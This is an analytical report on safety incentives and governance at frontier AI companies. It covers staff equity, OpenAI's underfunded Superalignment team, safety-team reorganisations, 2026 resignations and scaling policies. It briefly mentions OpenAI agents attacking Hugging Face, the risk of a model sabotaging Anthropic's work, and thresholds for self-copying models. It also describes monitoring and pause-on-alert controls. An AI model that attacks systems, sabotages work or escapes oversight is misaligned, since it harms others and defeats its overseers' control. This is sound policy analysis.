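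At the offer price of $83, such a stake is worth about $20 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $2 billion, or 110 times Amodei's pay for the year. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would reduce the personal loss to about $400 million. The pledge weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it, and a founder may still want more money to give away.

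Ordinary employees have much less influence over the price. Suppose a month of extra testing would lower Anthropic's value by 0.01%, or $150 million. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500, which is unlikely to affect anyone's judgement about a test. A founder would lose about $2 million. Shares matter most to the people who make the largest decisions, but in decisions about a long pause they matter to everyone. A 10% fall would cost the same employee $500,000, more than the $320,000 to $405,000 that Fore reports as the base salary for a senior software engineer.

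Staff who own shares also have a financial reason to avoid an accident that would ruin the company. But a shareholder can lose no more than the shares are worth, while the harm to outsiders could be far greater. Trout similarly argues that companies have less reason to be careful when their possible liabilities exceed their assets.

In 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they disparaged the company (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing it. Some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their shares, so the rule may have discouraged criticism without being enforced.

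Once employees have sold enough shares, they can afford to refuse a task or leave. Amodei has reportedly worried that this wealth could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission. Kokotajlo was concerned about how incentives affect belief. He was not surprised that AI companies decide that humanity would benefit if they won the race, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". This is difficult to test from outside, because sincere and self-interested employees would both support the company's success.

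### The promise to the Superalignment team

Compute is the scarcest resource inside a frontier AI company, and OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case of safety researchers failing to get it. The company announced the team in July 2023 under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

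One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the company could have kept it exactly while safety research received a shrinking share of the total. If total compute grew 2.2-fold a year, for example, the original 20% would be about 9% of the total after one year and 2% after three.

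Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Tech Brew cites a later *New Yorker* report that the team got only about 1–2% of compute, on the oldest hardware. That would fit the interpretation that most of the compute would come in the fourth year, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it.

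Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a director to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Either way, the team depended on the support of senior managers to get compute that OpenAI had publicly promised.

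Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's criticism by thanking him and calling for more safety work. They preferred rigorous testing of models in development to theoretical work on future ones. A company can reasonably hold that view, but it should then say it has changed its plan. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the missing compute.

The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one source it had too little compute for its more ambitious ideas. Safety teams are at a disadvantage when they request compute because they can rarely estimate how much harm they will prevent, whereas a product team can say how many customers the same chips will serve. That disadvantage grows when compute is scarce. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute roughly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026, so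 each dollar of compute reserved for safety research came to mean about three times as much in lost sales.

### What became of OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI moved Superalignment's remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. Several later teams were also short-lived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes the most recent dispute.

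| Team | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | To find ways of controlling AI far more intelligent than people | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | To advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | It ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | To promote OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity | OpenAI disbanded it by February 2026 and moved its seven staff to other teams |
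| Preparedness | To assess catastrophic risks from models and design ways to contain them | OpenAI divided responsibility among senior staff by July 2026, but denies disbanding the team |

Mission Alignment was a team of seven whose job was to promote a mission, so it was hardly a replacement for Superalignment, a technical research group, although The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor.

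The list makes safety work at OpenAI look smaller than it is. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on OpenAI's board, said during the court case between Elon Musk and the company that about 200 people there worked on safety. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports that he listed groups for safeguards, preparedness, alignment, rules for model behaviour and investigations. He also said that other teams had taken over some of the disbanded teams' research. His figure covers a much broader range of work than Kokotajlo's count of 30, so comparing them doesn't show that more people now work on long-term dangers.

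In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that this would give safety an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a product. Holmström and Milgrom's argument for separate jobs supports the critics if Glaese is judged mainly on research output. Chen's argument is stronger if safety staff previously saw models too late to change them.

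The *Financial Times* later reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of that month. OpenAI told Constantin that it had not disbanded the team, and that leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that responsibility is now divided by subject. Constantin argued that no single team had the whole picture anymore. This could matter for a model that is moderately dangerous in several ways at once, though Jain might provide the overview.

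OpenAI's conduct that summer gives some support to Chen. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and expanded its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. The company also moved safety and alignment research to its new secure systems before other work. Managers who refused the Superalignment team's requests in 2023 and 2024 faced a distant danger, but by 2026 the danger had already appeared in the news. OpenAI's response showed that it could find compute for safety after an incident, but it is weaker evidence that the company would do so for research with no immediate use.

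### A comparison of four companies

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) looks for a wider pattern at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean formal ethical oversight that has little effect on a company's decisions. This differs from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for appearances. Under ethics suppression, staff may be entirely sincere about their principles.

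Frimpong read company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work and coded them by hand under five headings: formal ethics structures, their authority, competitive pressure, staff's ability to raise or delay a concern, and the result. Frimpong recorded a pattern only when several independent sources supported it.

All four companies had visible structures for responsible AI, but Frimpong judged that these were often advisory and lost influence when competition increased. Google spread responsibility across engineering, legal, policy, product and research staff, which made disputes harder to settle. The main tension at OpenAI was between safety oversight and rapid release. Meta tended to respond to problems after deployment. Microsoft had the most developed procedures, and Frimpong found less visible conflict there.

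The study can show that this pattern is plausible and give it a useful name, but it cannot show that competition caused it. Frimpong chose only companies that faced strong competition and had documented controversies, so the study has no comparison company without that pressure. Frimpong counts even Microsoft, which had little visible conflict, as evidence that mature oversight remains at risk, so it is hard to see what result would have contradicted the theory. The timing also fits the theory poorly, because Google's best-known disputes, over the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, took place in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT set off the current race.

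Frimpong acknowledges that one person coded all the material and that the study had no interviews or internal records. The study therefore can't show whether safety staff earned less or waited longer for promotion. A stronger study would follow decisions at one company before and after a rival's launch, or compare companies that give their safety staff different powers.

Frimpong recommends bringing ethical review into development early while keeping it separate from commercial incentives. This advice is more useful than the paper's causal claim. OpenAI could follow it by having safety staff work alongside researchers but report to someone whose pay doesn't depend on launches.

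### What rewards caution

A reputation for safety helps a company recruit. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, and people with their skills are hard to replace. The reputation helps only while staff believe it, so a company has some reason to protect it even when a precaution is expensive.

Safety can also help sales. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, which don't want an AI agent to delete their records or leak customer data. But customers mainly pay for protection from harm to themselves. Trout argues that markets do much less to prevent catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. A company that prevents such an accident also shares the benefit with its rivals, since a disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation. Sales therefore give companies a good incentive to make products reliable, but only a weak one to fund research on losing control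 of AI.

Some companies give safety staff the power to stop work. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises its highest alert, it notifies the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so uncertainty leads to a pause by default. The rule covers training and internal use. In 2024, OpenAI also gave a board committee led by Kolter the authority to delay releases.

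People with such authority also need carefully designed rewards. In the earlier example, a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and releasing it is worth 40 on average. A safety officer who is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for good releases would still block it. This is the measurement problem in reverse, because the benefits lost to a delay are hard to see. A fixed salary and a record of the reasons for each decision would be fairer than judging the officer by accidents alone.

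Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's directors, is meant to avoid the influence of shares altogether. Its trustees get no share of the profits, so they can support a costly delay without losing money, though they may not recognize when one is necessary. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and they have the most to lose if the share price falls.

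## What cautious staff do when they disagree

Most employees of an AI company can't choose its directors or stop a launch. If they think the company is taking too much risk, they can resign, or they can stay and try to change its decisions. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice.

Hirschman noticed that people leaving an organisation (exit) can weaken complaints from within it (voice). When a public school gets worse, the parents who care most are often the first to move their children to a private school, so the public school loses the people who would have complained most effectively. But managers also listen more closely to a critic who could leave. Loyalty keeps people around long enough to argue, but it can also keep them quiet.

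### How departures change a team

Suppose ten people are deciding how long to test a new model. One wants one week, another wants two, and so on up to ten, so the average is 5.5 weeks. Each will quit if the team's average is at least four weeks shorter than the time they want.

The person who wants ten weeks leaves, and the average falls to 5 weeks. The person who wants nine weeks would have stayed on the original team, but now wants four weeks more than the average and leaves too. The average falls to 4.5 weeks. Nobody else quits, because the most cautious person remaining wants eight weeks, only 3.5 more than the average. If the team tests for the average time, it now tests for a week less than before, although nobody has changed their mind.

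If the most cautious member had stayed and persuaded nobody, the average would still be 5.5 weeks. If that member had persuaded each of the other nine to accept one more week, the average would have risen to 6.4 weeks.

Earlier departures seem to have contributed to a later one at OpenAI. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that Rosie Campbell resigned partly because the company's culture had changed after many important colleagues left. A company can hire cautious people to restore the balance, but they may not want to join after several public resignations.

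### The resignations of 2026

At least four senior people left Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI within a week in February, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Two were xAI cofounders who left with friendly messages. The other two raised ethical objections.

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a letter that he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) quotes his warning about "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He planned to study poetry. The letter was sincere but too general for outsiders to check much of it.

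Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected in the *New York Times* to advertising in ChatGPT, whose users had confided in it on an unprecedented scale. Hitzig predicted that the need for revenue would lead OpenAI to override its own rules. OpenAI says that it will label advertisements and that they won't influence the chatbot's answers, a promise anyone can check later. The dispute has little to do with forecasts of very powerful AI.

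In July, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left after the company merged its safety and research teams, The Next Web reported. The timing suggests a disagreement but doesn't prove one.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes his view that "neither company is acting responsibly". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

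Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race might later "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing on. His post had more than 115 million views within days, although Lichtenberg (*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026) pointed out that others had already given much the same warning.

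Two of Coxon's colleagues supported parts of his account while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

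Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, and about two weeks later wrote *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). Benton said it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI over the way the company worked, announcing his decision in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years there and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its written rules for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

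Robinson criticized iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to use several layers of protection, as nuclear power plants do, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He described his former colleagues as smart and well-meaning, but thought they could not be careful enough while the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

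*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesperson said the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. OpenAI had cancelled a launch that same week because the model failed its safety tests, so it did not always put its schedule first. But Robinson argued that a company should plan to prevent failures instead of relying on its ability to react to them, and most of the measures in the reply could be part of either approach.

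Nuclear engineers also learned from accidents, including Three Mile Island in 1979. They could design protections in advance because they understood reactor physics far better than anyone understands how a large AI model behaves. Robinson's comparison therefore works better for precautions a company can control, such as isolating its test systems and requiring a second person's approval, than for predicting what a new model will do.

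### Whether safety staff should leave

Five days after Robinson's essay, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged others to follow in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He admitted that he had dismissed warnings about AI for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and suggested that they might be making the same mistake.

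Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that America must get to recursive self-improvement before China, and each company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such systems safely, and he doesn't expect adequate regulation in time. He wants researchers to leave the companies and join organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He was therefore also recruiting for his own organisation, though anyone asking researchers to leave would need to suggest where they might go.

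He also concedes that there are real reasons to stay, mainly that insiders have more information and resources. Coxon described a more resigned version of this view among his colleagues, who thought the race would go on anyway and that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Benton's former colleagues feared that if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place.

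A resignation slows development more or less depending on the person's job. If researchers' labour and compute matter equally to progress in algorithms, as Cotra assumed, a company that lost 10% of its capability researchers and could not replace them would improve its algorithms about 5% more slowly. This effect would shrink as AI takes over more of the research. If half of a company's safety researchers left, development would continue at the same speed, with half as many people studying the dangers.

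Bengio's advice is therefore more persuasive for someone like Coxon, who trained models, than for someone who tests them. A safety researcher who can delay a launch, improve monitoring or get compute for neglected work may do more good by staying. If managers repeatedly ignore the same person, the case for leaving is stronger, particularly if that person would have some influence over the company in their next job. Benton's move to METR may be the best example, because METR's staff can examine unreleased models and internal figures but answer to a different employer.

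### The employees' statement of July 2026

On 28 July, 1,134 employees tried speaking out instead by publishing *Pacing the Frontier*, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The number soon reached 1,171, and Nolan put it above 1,300 by September.

The signers included some of the most senior people in the industry:

| Company | Senior signers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer; Jack Clark and Chris Olah, cofounders |
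| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Anca Dragan, vice president for AI safety and alignment; Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |
| Thinking Machines | John Schulman, chief scientist |

The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Governments, companies and society might then need more time to strengthen security and oversight, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world control how fast automated AI research advances.

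The signers did not ask anyone to pause or slow down immediately, and they did not say which capabilities should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last or who should decide. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the necessary mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

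Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, so their employees did not defy them by signing it. The signatures still show that many people at rival companies agreed on the problem, but they are poor evidence of how many would support a demand that their own employer opposed.

A joint statement is also safer for each person who signs it. Suppose AI companies would punish at most ten people for speaking out, and each would lose $500,000. A lone critic would lose all $500,000. If 1,171 people speak together and the companies choose ten at random, each signer's expected loss is only about $4,300. In practice, a company would struggle to punish junior staff for signing the same text as its chief scientist.

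Employees may also keep quiet because each thinks nobody else is worried. Schulman said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows others share a concern and knows that the others know it too. That makes it less risky for the next person to raise the concern in a meeting. However, a large group has to agree on its wording. More than a thousand people could support developing the tools for a slowdown, but probably far fewer would have signed a demand to use them that month.

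### Legal limits on speaking up

Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to cancel departing employees' vested shares if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After press reports about the agreements, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

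In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has partly filled this gap since January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company may not punish these employees or use a contract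 to silence them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The act would probably not have covered Coxon, whose job was to improve training, or Robinson's general complaint about culture. It also protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside researcher has no protection under it.

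Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared information with an external AI safety group (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Joshua Achiam, who stepped down as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, accepted that safety researchers could not be free to disclose every technical secret, but he said it was crucial to know what kind of information the three had shared. Without knowing that, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting valuable secrets or punishing a warning, and remaining staff may decide to say nothing to outsiders.

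The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects staff of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee could use it if Anthropic hid a serious danger from investors. It would be little help to someone who thinks Anthropic has described the danger honestly and is going ahead anyway.

### What resignations prove

People who resign in public are not a representative sample of staff. They are probably more worried than their colleagues, and satisfied employees rarely write essays saying so. Any large company will also have some unhappy staff, however well it behaves.

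Suppose a careless AI company has a 90% chance of at least one public resignation over safety in a given year, and a careful one has a 60% chance. If an outsider starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be either, a resignation raises the probability that it is careless from 50% to only 60%. A credible report that managers skipped a required test would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of such a report is 50% at a careless company and 5% at a careful one, the report alone would raise the probability from 50% to 91%.

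Coxon's resignation is weak evidence that Anthropic had already cut corners, since he said he hadn't seen it do so. It is better evidence of what the company's staff believe, particularly because Hubinger and Marks agreed with him and did not resign. Robinson's account is stronger evidence of how OpenAI works, because he had seen 12 launches from the inside and objected to a recurring pattern rather than a single decision.

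Critics also question the motives of people who leave. 爱范儿 quotes an online proposal that anyone who resigns from an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. This is reasonable, and knowing what a company's defenders stand to gain would be just as useful. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in it would have vested, so resigning cost him money. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but calling OpenAI irresponsible was unlikely to make them more valuable.

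Coxon's financial sacrifice makes it more credible that he is sincere, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Insiders may know about failed tests and unreleased models, but they have no similar advantage in predicting whether AI will cause human extinction. Their accounts of what happened inside the company therefore deserve more weight than their estimates of extinction risk.

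## Written rules that tie caution to capability thresholds

A resignation can draw attention to a danger, but it doesn't oblige the company to act. Frontier AI companies have tried to bind themselves by publishing frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a company sets levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and decides in advance what it will do when a model reaches one.

The purpose of these rules is to decide on precautions early. A manager who considers a precaution in the week before a launch knows how much revenue a delay will cost. Someone who writes the rule two years ahead doesn't know which model it will delay, so they have less reason to weaken it.

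Anthropic published the first policy tying precautions to capability thresholds, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic addresses those laws mainly through a separate document, so most of the Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary promise that the company can change.

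### From a test result to a safeguard

Anthropic has already added major safeguards because of its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), now in force, a model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

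Anthropic starts with quick tests of biological knowledge. When it rewrote the policy in February, it explained that its models had begun to pass most of these tests (Anthropic, 2026). It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Suppose 95% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones pass such a test. If a model was equally likely to be either before the test, a pass raises the probability that it is dangerous from 50% to only 54%.

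Better evidence about a model's capabilities takes longer to collect. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, the company has a more powerful model. Anthropic calls this problem the "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic responded to the uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025. Automated classifiers screen users' requests and the model's answers, with exemptions for trusted users. The company pays outsiders to find ways around these classifiers. It also guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy.

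The rule worked as Anthropic had hoped. The company says it developed better classifiers to comply, and that the burden on its operations was reasonable. But this was a fairly easy test of such rules, because Anthropic could build the safeguards without help from governments or competitors.

### The 2023 promise and its exceptions

The original policy set safety levels that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. If Anthropic could not implement the required safeguards before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could do catastrophic damage unless measures kept the risk acceptable.

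The promise to pause always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, had a much broader exception, in a footnote. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then also make the case for regulation to the US government. Many readers took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

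Anthropic also relaxed smaller rules. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) recorded that one round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The same revision removed a rule that would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards if a model became able to copy itself and operate independently. That ability would now prompt more testing and faster preparation instead.

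In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, the company decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model rather than from the few employees able to steal one. The argument is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as it came into use.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

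The largest revision came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it would carry out the plans whatever its competitors did, but wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if the required safeguards are not ready | No general promise to pause; Anthropic promises to delay only in two competitive situations |
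| Security against state-backed theft of weights | A requirement at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that can do the work of an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level | Anthropic drops this threshold and keeps only a higher one, for a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger, including some unreleased models |
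| Future safety work | Loosely defined safeguards for later models | A public roadmap of specific goals, which are not binding |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already used. It changed what it would have to do as its models became more dangerous.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its ambiguous test results had done little to persuade other companies or governments to act. It had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time its models neared the higher thresholds, but American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

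Its main argument was that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. If an admission could mean a pause, employees who wanted to continue would look for ways to interpret the tests favourably. A company that can admit the danger and still proceed has less reason to hide it, but its admission also does less to protect people.

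*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the change, predicted that some people would be upset to lose the feeling that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, whose crew tied him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The post correctly notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, which weakens the comparison because Odysseus could not untie himself.

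### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. It uses the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
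| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

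The appendix contains no promise to delay when a competitor is close and has weak safeguards, or safeguards that Anthropic cannot assess. That may well be the most common situation. Suppose three competitors are near the frontier, and Anthropic has a 70% chance of finding strong evidence that each one is careful enough. If those chances are independent, it has only a 34% chance of finding such evidence for all three, so the second promise would probably not apply even in a fairly careful industry.

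In April 2026 Anthropic added that it could still pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The addition confirms that Anthropic may pause but doesn't require it to.

The policy does add a check on using competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models are already dangerous, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high, the report must also describe what the company has done to warn the public and seek regulation. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so at least some of the people approving the decision would not profit from it.

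### The value of a promise that a company can revise

Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3.0 but came to prefer it to the alternatives. If Anthropic had left its promise to pause in place, it would either have paused and fallen behind, or used the exception and had a reason to understate how much danger it was adding. They thought it was better to drop a promise openly than to keep one the company would not honour.

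Williams and Freund still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise would have attracted far more public attention than admitting to high risk in a published report. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments. Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest some inexpensive additions, such as minimum staffing for the work in the roadmap and board approval before the company deploys models above a certain level.

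A harsher objection is that a promise is worth little if the company revises it when it starts to constrain it. The timing supports this. On 10 February Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold, which removed its obligation to provide an explanation if a model crossed it. It had already voluntarily published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, though, and this covered some of what that explanation would have included.

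In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz takes these policies seriously but no longer expects companies to follow them to the letter. He expects a company to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't technically crossed one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But he wants them to honour thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people hurrying toward a release will always find a reason why it doesn't.

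The record fits his description quite well. Anthropic has kept the safeguards it could afford and had already built, and it has dropped the rule that might have stopped it from training models. The company only has to publish a revision by the day the revision takes effect. If every relaxation had to be published six months before it took effect, managers could not rewrite a rule to suit an imminent launch, and the company could still correct its mistakes.

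### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. This requirement keeps a form of the pause that Anthropic later dropped.

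OpenAI has promised to do more than Anthropic, but its threshold for using that pause is much higher, so Anthropic has to respond much earlier. For self-improvement, OpenAI's Critical level means either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress.

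The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

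These conditions are better than a simple right to match the competition, but they could still allow standards to fall. If criminals can already use one unprotected model, a second adds less danger than the first, and a third adds even less, so each company could correctly conclude that its own model added little. A company would also need few safeguards to stay more protective than a rival with almost none. Anthropic's appendix has a different weakness, since it starts from modest promises and adds stronger ones only when the company knows enough about its competitors.

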